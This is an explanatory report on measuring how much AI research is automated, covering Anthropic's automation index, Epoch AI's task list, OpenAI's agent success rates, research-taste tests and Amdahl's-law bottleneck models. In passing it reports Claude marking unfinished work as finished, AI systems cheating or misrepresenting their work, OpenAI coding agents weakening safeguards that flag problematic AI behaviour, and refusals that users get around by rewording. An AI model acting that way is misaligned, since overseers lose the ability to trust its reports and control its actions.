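Owen, who works at Epoch AI, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work. Their descriptions fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work.

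Owen divided the first four areas into eight kinds of work and recorded how easy each looked to automate. Writing prototypes, debugging, and monitoring training runs looked easier to automate than high-level planning and analysing results. It was unclear from the interviews how hard it would be to automate detailed planning, making systems more efficient, and organising training across many machines.

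The share of work that looked easier to automate depends on how finely the work is divided. Three of the eight kinds of work looked easier, or 38%. But none of the four broader areas looked easier throughout, because designing experiments includes efficiency work as well as debugging, and running experiments includes organising the machines as well as watching them. Counting by broad area would therefore have given a share of zero.

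The interviews also showed why weighting tasks by time can give different results from weighting them by importance. High-level planning took relatively little of the researchers' time, but they considered it crucial to a project's productivity. Some participants' descriptions of their work suggested that AI able to pass the coding and debugging tests Owen showed them could automate half their hours. One participant warned that the effect on research might be much larger or smaller than the share of hours automated. As a next step, Owen proposed measuring how long researchers spend on each task, since eight interviews can't provide reliable weights.

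All eight participants expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results. Less than two years later, Claude agents designed every experiment in Anthropic's project on weak supervisors. This project is a reason to be careful with any list based on people's expectations about which tasks AI will learn first, though one project doesn't prove the forecast wrong for research in general.

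### Epoch AI's list

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list of more than sixty tasks that people at a leading AI company do to develop AI. Its researchers reviewed earlier work and brainstormed every task they could think of, then grouped the tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

Each category has inputs and outputs. The "run" category, for example, could take in a finished benchmark with its supporting software and produce a set of results. It has three subcategories:

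- monitoring runs, which means watching training and tests in progress, catching problems and getting the run back on course
- operating hardware, which means keeping large groups of machines healthy, busy and quick to recover
- keeping AI services stable and fast for the people who use them.

Each subcategory contains individual tasks. This breakdown is far more specific than O\*NET's, which would probably cover all three subcategories with a phrase about hardware and software.

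Epoch AI considered organising the list by stage of model development instead: the main training run, later training, and use. It decided against this partly because tasks such as writing code for experiments would appear under several stages. The repeats would distort any share calculated by counting tasks, since a task listed three times would count three times.

The researchers split a task if AI would plausibly take over parts of it at very different times. Under this rule, noticing that a training run has failed and deciding whether to abandon it should probably be separate tasks, because AI could become reliable at spotting failures long before anyone trusts it to give up on an expensive run.

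The rule makes it easier to score each task clearly, since fewer tasks combine an easy part with a hard one. But it relies on forecasts, and the 2024 interviews show how quickly those can go out of date. Epoch AI also used finer divisions for tasks that require research taste, such as deciding whether to use a training method on a larger scale, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. This is sensible for studying the disagreement, but in a share calculated by counting tasks, it gives judgement more weight because judgement has more entries.

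Epoch AI then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI automates. The examples in the last column of this table are hypothetical and all concern looking after a training run.

| Level | What AI and people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer watches the charts alone |
| 1: marginal | AI is occasionally convenient, but the work and who does it stay the same | The engineer asks AI what an error message means |
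| 2: assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the logs and the engineer checks them |
| 3: collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | AI finds the fault and writes a fix, and the engineer decides whether and how to use it |
| 4: leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | Asked to keep the run healthy, AI repairs it and the engineer approves the result |
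| 5: autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI keeps the run healthy for weeks and nobody watches |

A human junior researcher with a manager works at about level 4 on this scale. If "fully automate" requires AI to reach level 5 on every task, the AI needs more independence than the employee it would replace. But at level 4, a person may still do a small part of the task, which a strict whole-role definition wouldn't allow.

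Averaging the ratings can also mislead, because the levels are ranks, and the step from 3 to 4 needn't be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. Suppose AI is at level 4 on half the tasks in one job and level 2 on the other half, while in another job it is at level 3 on every task. Both jobs average 3, but AI leads half the tasks in the first and none in the second.

### Anthropic's automation index

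Epoch AI's researchers had to rate the tasks from outside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic used the same scale to rate its own work.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It organised them into a tree with 542 nodes, much like Epoch AI's categories, subcategories and tasks. The 378 nodes at the finest level are specific kinds of task, and the other 164 are broader groups. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model judged the automation level.

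The finest level of Anthropic's list has about six times as many entries as Epoch AI's list, with an average of about 40 sampled tasks per entry. Anthropic built its list from traces of real work, while Epoch AI drew on earlier studies and its researchers' own ideas. Anthropic's list should therefore be more likely to include routine tasks that nobody would think to mention in an interview or a brainstorm.

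The company published these results for August 2026:

| Automation level | Share of measured work |
|---|---|
| 5: autonomous | 0% |
| 4: leads | about 26% |
| 3: collaborates | at least 64% |
| 0 to 2 | less than 10% |

The last two rows follow from Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. In February, AI had led less than 1% of it.

Someone could use this dataset to say that AI has automated none of Anthropic's research and development, about a quarter of it, or nearly all of it. "None" is correct if automation means that people have almost nothing left to do, and "a quarter" is correct if people may still supervise and approve. "Nearly all" is a stretch because it counts work in which a person gives close direction and makes the decisions, which most people would call using a tool.

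Averaging the levels gives another answer. The average is between 2.96 and 3.26, depending on how much of the remaining work is at levels 0, 1 and 2. Dividing by the maximum of 5 would make Anthropic's research about 59–65% automated. But this counts every task at level 3 as three-fifths automated, and there is no good reason to think that fraction is right.

The results are also an average across all of the company's research and development, which can hide an automated role as well as a closed line of research. If junior researchers did a fifth of the work, and AI led all of their tasks and 7.5% of everyone else's, the company would still report 26% (20 + 0.075 × 80). To find out whether AI could do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic would have to identify which of the 378 kinds of task belong to that job and publish the results for those.

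Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish the measures regularly. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Regular publication would make the evidence less patchy, though it would still be voluntary.

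### Can Claude grade its own work?

Using a language model to rate tasks isn't unusual, and it may be the only practical way to rate 15,000 of them. But here the model is rating work done by its own family of models, for the company that makes them.

Claude's ratings could be too high if an agent logs a completed task and a colleague later fixes the result without recording the fix. Anthropic has found cases in which Claude reported work as finished when it wasn't, so agents' accounts of their own work need checking. The ratings could instead be too low if a researcher uses an agent for most of a task and then writes it up as though no AI had been involved.

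Errors at the boundary between levels 3 and 4 matter most because so much of the work is at level 3. Suppose the judge wrongly moved one in ten level 3 tasks up to level 4 and made no other mistakes. The true level 3 share would then be about 71% rather than 64%, and the true AI-led share would be about 19% rather than 26%. If the judge instead moved one in ten level 4 tasks down to level 3, the true AI-led share would be about 29%. Moving tasks up changes the result more because there are more tasks at level 3 to misjudge.

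Mistakes of this size couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. So the trend is better evidence than the level, unless the judge was much more generous with the August work or the records changed a lot between February and August. But a threshold usually depends on the level. A company with a 25% threshold would have crossed it according to the published figure, but not if the true share was 19%.

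Using a separate Claude as the judge means that the model that gathers the evidence doesn't also decide the result, but two Claude models may make the same mistakes. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary on a Korean programming forum, says outside verification would need a common method and a check of the judge by a third party or by another company's model.

The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed could rate a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's answers, concentrating on tasks near the boundary. Their judgement would be imperfect too, given METR's doubts about how well staff surveys measure AI's contribution. But if their ratings differed from Claude's mostly in one direction, Anthropic could correct for the difference.

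Automatic records can help too. In a study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic had a model classify each session as one of nine kinds of work, then compared the labels with records such as whether the session had added any lines of code. A similar check for the automation index could count how often a person stepped in during a task. Frequent intervention would suggest level 3, and a single approval at the end would suggest level 4. This check would be imperfect because one intervention might take two seconds and another might change the whole project.

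### What gets into the sample

In a random sample of 15,000 tasks, a result of 26% would have a margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points. A bigger concern is that some kinds of work may be more likely than others to leave a record.

If the sample favours work with good records, it may overstate AI's share of the work, because agents automatically log what they do, while people solve problems in conversation or in their heads. Including Slack messages helps, but they don't capture a question that two researchers settle over lunch.

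Rare tasks are also easy to miss. Suppose a company's staff and agents carry out a million tasks in a month, and one of them is the decision to start a major training run. A random sample of 15,000 tasks would have a 1.5% chance of including it. Missing that decision hardly matters under a task-share definition based on time or count. It could change the result under the whole-role definition, because AI might do every sampled task while a person still makes the most important decision of the month. A company that wants to claim full automation should therefore search deliberately for rare tasks rather than rely on a random sample.

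A list based on July's work also leaves out anything people had stopped doing by then, perhaps because AI had made it unnecessary. The index measures work that AI actually did, so its figures could change even if the abilities of Anthropic's models stayed the same. Anthropic expects the figures to change if developers agree to slow down together.

### Which tasks count most

The 26% also depends on how tasks are weighted. If each of the 378 kinds of task counted equally, 26% would be about 98 kinds. If each of the 15,000 sampled tasks counted equally, it would be about 3,900 tasks. These may not be the same work, since the 98 kinds could contain 2,000 of the sampled tasks or 8,000.

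Research can also be weighted by the computing power it uses. Anthropic also published figures on computing for one week in July 2026, and Park reports that safety research received 6% of the computing for AI research and development, but 12% of the computing for the part that AI led. The AI-led share of computing was therefore about twice as high in safety research as in AI research and development overall.

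To see why, suppose AI led 25 of every 100 units of computing. Safety research would account for 3 of those 25 units and 6 of the full 100. AI would then lead half of safety research (3 of 6 units) but only 23% of everything else (22 of 94). These percentages would change if AI led more or less than 25 units, but the AI-led share of safety research would still be twice the overall average.

With these weights, AI could take over all safety research and add only a few points to the company's total. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models, so its share of computing doesn't reflect the effort that goes into it. The same is true of choosing experiments or reviewing a colleague's argument, which use almost no computing. Weighting by computing helps show who controls the most expensive resource, but it is a poor measure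 of how much of a researcher's job AI can do.

### Dividing the same week differently

Splitting the junior researcher's coding into smaller tasks raises the share by count but not the share by time. Other ways of dividing the same 40 hours have different effects. In this table, the four coding tasks are writing new code, debugging, testing and making the code faster.

| Task list | AI can do | Share by count | Share by time |
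|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 5 of 10 | 50% | 82.5% |
| Coding split into four | 8 of 13 | 62% | 82.5% |
| Choosing experiments split into four, none of which AI can do | 5 of 13 | 38% | 82.5% |
| Choosing experiments split into obvious choices (1 hour), which AI can do, and difficult ones (2 hours) | 6 of 11 | 55% | 85% |
| Three broad tasks | 1 of 3 | 33% | 32.5% |
| One task, "do research" | 0 of 1 | 0% | 0% |

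The three broad tasks are doing experiments (23 hours of coding, running jobs and choosing the next experiment), learning and reporting (13 hours of analysis, reading and writing up) and working with colleagues (4 hours). AI can do only the second in full. It can also do the 20 hours of coding and running jobs, but these don't count as automated because the first task now includes three hours of choosing the next experiment, which AI can't do.

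Even when tasks are weighted by time, the share of work that AI can do depends on how the work is divided. Splitting a task that AI can already do in full doesn't change the share, but splitting a task that AI can do only in part raises it, because the part AI can do is then counted.

Splitting tasks into smaller ones never lowers the share by time, as long as the hours and the standard for each piece stay the same. A task that AI can do in full contributes the same number of hours before and after the split, while a task that AI can't do in full contributes none before the split and may contribute some after it. The share by count can rise or fall.

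A finer list also lets the share by count show smaller changes. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic divided AI development into two categories, engineering and research. With two categories and a strict standard for each, the share by count could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. With 378, it can change in steps of about a quarter of a percentage point, so an outsider can follow the trend. But two companies that both report 26% may mean different things unless they use the same list.

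How someone labels a piece of work has a similar effect. In Anthropic's Claude Code study, about 56% of sessions were for coding: 25% for writing code, 26% for fixing it, and 5% for testing or orchestrating it. Planning and exploring accounted for 14%. But each session got only one label, for its main purpose. If a programmer spent ten minutes planning and fifty minutes writing code, the planning would not be counted. The 14% is therefore the share of sessions mainly about planning or exploring, and the share of time people spend on these tasks could be higher.

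Under the whole-role definition, AI has not automated the job in any row of the table. But this answer stays the same across the lists only if they all cover the same work, and no list covers everything the job involves.

### Work that isn't on the list

Some of the missing work is coordination that people don't think of as a task. A researcher hears that another team has had trouble with a dataset and avoids it, or notices that a colleague is about to repeat a failed experiment. Psychologists who study jobs call this "contextual performance" and distinguish it from performance on the job's own tasks. It includes helping colleagues and supporting the organisation in ways that no job description lists. Putka and colleagues propose 16 measures of AI's impact for O\*NET, four of which concern contextual performance.

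The junior researcher's list includes half an hour a week for gathering context from colleagues, but that covers only the questions the researcher knows to ask. Researchers also learn much useful information without asking. An AI that could do all ten tasks might still waste a week on an experiment that its colleagues knew would fail. A company would be more likely to discover this problem by giving the AI the job for a month than by adding an eleventh task to the list.

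If a company expands its task list to include work that AI creates, such as directing agents and investigating their mistakes, the share of tasks led by AI can fall even though AI is doing more. For example, if AI leads 26 of 100 tasks and the company adds 20 that people do, AI's share drops to about 22%.

Epoch AI's scale makes tasks such as reviewing agents' output awkward to count. At level 4, a person already supervises, corrects and approves the AI's work. If reviewing is also listed as a separate task, the same hour counts twice, once as the supervision that keeps the original task at level 4 and again as a task that people still do. If it isn't listed, a researcher who spends the whole week reviewing might seem to have no job left. Reporting the hours of supervision separately would avoid both problems.

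Finally, Epoch AI acknowledges that future systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like current human research, which a task list based on human work would miss. Human researchers choose their experiments carefully because they have time for only a few. A large group of agents with enough computing power might instead try thousands of small variations and keep whatever worked. The agents would never need to become good at "choosing the next experiment", so that task could stay at 0 on the list for years while they made discoveries faster than the people who were good at it.

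## Which research tasks people still do, and why

OpenAI's AI agents complete some kinds of research work far more reliably than others. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often the agents finish tasks from its research staff without anyone stepping in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

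Agents' success rates varied widely by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for inference and serving, the software that runs a trained model and delivers its answers. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) writes that agents failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks. This overstates their failures, because the 75% includes any tasks that agents finished after a person helped.

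AI can be good at technical code. In Anthropic's speed test, Claude made training code run about 52 times faster, and a timer and a fixed set of checks showed whether each change had worked. Inference code at a large company has to work with many other systems, and it is probably much harder to tell whether a change has broken one of them.

The 79% may also be less impressive than it looks. If 70 of every 100 training runs have no problem, an agent that always reports "no problem" will be right 70% of the time and never catch one. To judge a monitor, we would need to know what share of the real problems it finds.

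Agents have taken over some informal work too. In September, OpenAI reported that fewer people were attending the sessions where several teams helped researchers fix broken experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. So AI can reduce researchers' need to ask colleagues for help, even if it has not become better at asking those colleagues for help itself.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", or careless output. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) provides similar evidence, estimating the effects of AI coding tools from the different dates at which 718 firms adopted them. Agents made programmers more productive, but a larger share of code changes needed revision, reviewers left more comments, and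 reviews took longer. The study covers software engineering in general, so the effects may differ in AI research.

### What counts as success

OpenAI used AI to judge whether its agents had succeeded. For the September report, an AI classifier looked for evidence of each task's outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and left out those with uncertain outcomes. The November comparison used an updated method, so the figures in the two reports aren't directly comparable.

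Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose the outcome is unclear for 30 of 100 tasks, and agents succeed on 32 of the other 70. The published success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Outcomes are probably unclear more often in open-ended work, such as analysing a surprising result, so the published rate gives too much weight to tasks where success is easy to see.

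According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had also needed at least one human intervention. That is a share of successes, while November's 35% is a share of all tasks in that group. If 35 of 100 tasks succeed without help and another 40 succeed with it, more than half of the successes needed help, but only 25 tasks failed. Agents can therefore be useful most of the time and still have a low success rate on their own.

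People sometimes intervene for reasons other than a gap in the AI's abilities. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. A classifier might count the engineer's answer as an intervention, even though Claude had done all the technical work.

The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate, and OpenAI cautions that this may have changed. Suppose that in both March and October, agents could finish 60% of clearly specified tasks and 10% of vague ones. If the share of delegated tasks that were clearly specified rose from 26% in March to 72% in October, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the increase.

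As agents improve, people may also give them harder work, which can hide the improvement by lowering the success rate. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between the start and middle of 2026. Grouping tasks by length corrects for some of this shift, but one three-hour task can be much vaguer than another.

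The success rates exclude tasks that researchers never delegate. In September, very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning. The 46% is therefore a share of the work people thought worth delegating, not the share of a researcher's job that AI can do.

Some work stays with people only because they aren't used to delegating it. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a few people at OpenAI seemed comfortable using many agents, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly. By the November report, more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Habits can evidently change within months, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do.

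### Two tests of judgement

Changes in what people delegate don't affect a test with fixed tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used such a test to measure one part of research taste, which is how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results when someone else has chosen the problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test described an experiment, a separate Claude model wrote and ran the code, and the model under test used the result to choose the next experiment. Each attempt could use one AI chip for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits and with the same Claude model writing the code.

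The score is the computing time the best expert attempt needs to reach a result, divided by the time the AI needs to reach the same result. If the expert takes 40 hours and the AI takes 20, the AI scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a score of 2.3, equivalent to reaching the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight tasks and the results vary greatly between them, but even the low end is slightly better than the experts.

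The efficiency with which leading models reach a good result has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

AI did much worse on *TASTE*, a test that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026. Models had to choose one proposal from each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

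With only 92 pairs, luck could easily move a score by ten percentage points in either direction, so it is unclear whether the best model was really better than guessing or the newer models worse than the earlier one. But the gap between 60% and 77% is larger than that, and the newer models did not narrow it.

Feedback is one likely reason for the difference between the two tests. In TasteVal, a model that chose a bad experiment could see the result and try something else. In TASTE, a model had to judge which of two proposals was better without trying either.

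Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores from the models on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither fall was statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the models because the experts could see their scores. Still, both models lost at least half of their efficiency, which suggests that much of their success depended on having a clear score to improve.

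The tests also define a correct answer differently. Jaffe and Sherburn used the results of experiments, while Baig, Joren and Benton used the preferences of experts, who might be wrong. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

Errors in the experts' labels can't easily explain a score near 50%. Suppose the labels identify the better proposal in 80% of pairs, and a model is right equally often whether the experts are right or wrong. A model that was always right would agree with 80% of the labels, and one that was right two thirds of the time would agree with 60%. Only a model that did no better than guessing would agree with 50%. So unless the experts' labels are little better than guesses, the newer models' scores suggest poor judgement about which safety research to pursue.

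If both results generalize, AI could automate improving models well before it could decide which safety research is worth doing. A company that averaged the two kinds of work would miss this difference.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a Claude model classify 540 of the AI models' submissions to TasteVal, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. Of those, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known methods, and 8% modified a known method. The tasks may not have required more originality, so these results don't establish that AI also lacks it.

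OpenAI staff said in interviews that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind the company's GPT-6 Astra model, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

The experts in TasteVal were clearly better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that determines the random elements of a run. A researcher who doesn't repeat experiments can spend weeks building on an improvement that was due to chance.

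### Why tasks stay with people

Apart from habit, there are four main reasons why a task might still need a person.

| Reason | Example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't do it | Some debugging tasks that take experienced people hours or days | A more capable model |
| AI does it too unreliably | Writing inference code | A more reliable model, or a better way to catch errors |
| AI isn't allowed to do it | Approving a large training run or a release | A decision by the company |
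| AI costs more than a person | Work that takes many attempts and a lot of checking | Cheaper attempts or cheaper checking |

Chan and colleagues write that AI systems can't complete some tasks at all, and that on others they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent what they have done. An average success rate doesn't distinguish inability from unreliability. A rate of 25% could mean that systems always succeed on a quarter of the tasks and never on the others, or that they have a one-in-four chance on every task.

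If an agent has a one-in-four chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, four attempts give a 68% chance of at least one success and ten give 94%. If the agent can never do the task, more attempts won't help. A company could find out which tasks agents sometimes complete by giving them the same tasks repeatedly. But repeated attempts are useful only if somebody can recognise the successful one. This is easy when a test shows whether the code works, but hard when the output is an argument about what a result means.

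It is becoming harder to say what AI can't do. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. People can't assume that the next model will fail a task that AI fails today.

The price of AI itself is seldom a good reason to use a person. An attempt by Opus 5.5 in TasteVal cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert. But unreliable work can be expensive because people have to check it. Suppose a task takes a person three hours at $119 an hour, the rate that Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts, for a total of $357. An agent's attempt costs $40, and a person needs an hour to check it, so each attempt costs $159. If attempts are independent and the checker always spots a failure, the average cost of a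 success is

cost per success = $159 ÷ success rate.

At a 25% success rate, each successful result costs $636, so having a person do the task would be cheaper. The cost falls to about $346 at a 46% success rate, slightly less than the person costs, and to about $201 at 79%. The human checker's time accounts for three quarters of the cost of each attempt. Even if the AI were free, each successful result at a 25% success rate would cost $476, still more than having the person do the task.

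OpenAI's spending suggests that its researchers find agents very valuable. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, and the answer doesn't mean that agents could do the work of that 40%.

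People also keep some tasks because AI lacks permission to do them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, senior people still hold the most consequential approvals. They may have good reason not to hand these over, even to a very capable AI. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. If a company also let such agents approve changes to its safeguards, greater ability would make them more dangerous.

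A model can also refuse a task. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight tasks in TasteVal, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated this as missing data rather than as a failure. An employer would still need someone else to do the task, but a refusal doesn't show that the model couldn't do it. The developer might be able to remove the refusal with more training, or a user might get around it by describing the task differently.

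### Which obstacles should delay a trigger

People still do some research tasks because AI can't do them or can't do them reliably, and others because AI isn't allowed to do them. A capability threshold should generally count as met once AI can do the tasks reliably, even if it isn't yet allowed to, because a company can change its rules much faster than it can build a safeguard.

If a required human approval were the only thing keeping a role from counting as automated, AI would meet the threshold the day the company dropped that rule, and a security project that takes a year would start a year too late. Pistillo and colleagues expect growing pressure to drop such rules, because a company gains more from removing the remaining human steps as AI does more of the work.

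A company can still count human approval as a benefit when it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. It could say that AI has reached the threshold and that a working approval process is one reason the risk is acceptable. The company would then be acknowledging what AI can do, and making clear that removing the approvals would remove a safeguard.

Unreliability should delay the trigger only if it would stop AI from doing the job in practice. AI that fails three times out of four could still make rapid progress at speeding up code, because it can try thousands of changes and time each one to find those that help. The same failure rate would stop it from doing work where an expert needs a day to check each result. A threshold could account for this difference if the AI is tested together with the automatic checks the company would actually use.

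High cost is a weak reason to expect delay because costs can fall suddenly. Jaffe and Sherburn cut the cost of running the model under test about fivefold, with no change in performance, by making better use of prompt caching, which avoids paying full price to process the same text again. Anthropic's workforce test limits AI's cost to five times a reference cost. A similar saving could take AI from 20 times the reference cost to four times, bringing it within the limit without any new ability.

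### What an entry-level job includes

An entry-level job includes a lot of work that AI may do unreliably, such as writing code and interpreting results, but very little that requires authority. Nobody asks a new researcher to approve a large training run or the release of a model. In the hypothetical junior researcher's week, the one hour of code review is the clearest example of authority, because a colleague may need a human reviewer's approval before a change can go ahead. The researcher also requests computing time, but somebody else decides whether to grant it.

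Junior researchers choose experiments but seldom decide which proposals a whole team should pursue, so the judgement they need is also closer to what TasteVal tests than to what TASTE tests. If Opus 5.5's result carried over to the junior researcher's projects, AI could choose the experiments too, which would bring its share of the week to 90%.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results might not carry over to frontier research. They warn that their tasks had clear scores, needed only one chip and required no coordination with other agents, unlike much frontier research. OpenAI's figures are another reason for caution. If four of the junior researcher's 14 coding hours involved inference code, and AI wasn't reliable enough to write it, AI's share of the researcher's total work would fall from 90% to 80%.

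Weaknesses like those in TASTE matter much more for Anthropic's workforce test, which also covers senior researchers. But even this test probably excludes most final decisions about training runs and releases, because chief executives and safety committees make them. AI could therefore meet either of Anthropic's thresholds based on research jobs while people still made those decisions.

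## How far the remaining human tasks slow the whole

Suppose AI does 90% of AI research and people still do the other 10%. If that 10% holds back everything else, progress may be only a little faster, and a company could reasonably wait until AI can do the last task before responding. If it doesn't, the danger could arrive while people are still doing their 10%.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest way to estimate the delay is Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. It is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors would speed up a program less than people hoped, because some steps can't be divided among them. The formula applies to any work in which one part gets faster and another doesn't.

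Take a project that used to need one unit of time. AI makes a share p of the work k times faster, so that share now takes p/k. The rest still takes 1 − p. The whole project is therefore faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k).

If AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, so it is about 5.3 times as fast. If AI makes that 90% 100 times faster, the project is about 9.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only 10 times as fast, because the 10% left to humans would still take as long as before.

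The 5.7-fold gain for the hypothetical junior researcher, who keeps seven of the 40 hours, is a limit of the same kind. If the researcher also has to spend six hours checking the AI's work, 13 hours of human work remain and the limit falls by nearly half, to 3.1.

A company can finish an urgent project sooner by splitting the human work among more people, but this doesn't raise the tenfold limit on what each person can produce. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work, and AI does 90 hours' worth in nine hours. With the remaining ten hours of human work, the project takes 19 hours. If a colleague who no longer has to write code does half of the human work at the same time, the project takes 14 hours, but the colleague has five fewer hours for their own project. To get past the tenfold limit, the company would have to hire more people. Some work is also hard to share, such as choosing the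 next experiment, especially if the choice depends on the last result.

Skipping human work raises the limit. If four of the ten human hours were meetings to coordinate people who no longer write code, the company can drop those meetings, and each person can then produce up to 100 ÷ 6, or about 17, times as much as before.

Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before. A researcher who has little time to think but can get code written with almost no effort might run 50 crude experiments instead of designing five good ones. People who disagree about the last 10% mainly need to settle how well this works.

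### Weak links

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. In one common version, x is the work that AI speeds up, y is the work it doesn't, and output is

Y = (p·x^ρ + (1 − p)·y^ρ)^(1/ρ).

ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which measures how readily one kind of work can replace the other. If code becomes 1% cheaper relative to thinking, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more code relative to thinking. The elasticity is the same for any quantities of code and thinking, so economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function.

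When σ is close to 0, extra units of one kind of work add almost nothing without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones, so the scarcer kind determines output. When σ is 1, more of either kind always raises output, though with diminishing returns. When σ is above 1, the company can do well with mostly one kind of work.

Kwa (2026) gives the gain in output when AI makes a share p of the original work k times faster and people divide their time in the best way:

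gain = (p·k^(σ−1) + 1 − p)^(1/(σ−1)).

At σ = 0 the formula is Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 it needs a separate calculation, which gives k^p. The table shows the gain when AI speeds up 90% of the work.

| Elasticity (σ) | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Limit as AI gets ever faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 63 | none |
| 2 | 9.1 | 90 | none |

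The elasticity makes a modest difference when AI is ten times faster than people, but an enormous one when it is 100 times faster. Evidence from today's companies may therefore be of little use for estimating how much the last human tasks would slow much faster AI.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) makes the best-known economic argument for a tight limit. It builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that as some industries become very productive, their products get cheap, and an economy spends more and more of its income on the things that are still hard to produce. If σ (the elasticity of substitution between tasks) is below 1, growth then depends on tasks that are essential but improve slowly, however good machines get at the others. But growth could explode in the paper's model if machines took over every task in producing new ideas.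 This supports the whole-role definition, because the outcome depends on whether the last task is automated.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti extended the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), using a model fitted to the history of automation in the United States. They conclude that automation will speed up growth, but only gradually, over decades. Rapidly improving machines might do most tasks while output still depends on the tasks people do, which are the "weak links".

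A national economy has many weak links that an AI company doesn't, such as building houses and caring for patients. An AI company can also more freely change how it does research when one part becomes cheap. So the conclusion about the economy could be right even if AI research sped up dramatically.

### When one bad step spoils the rest

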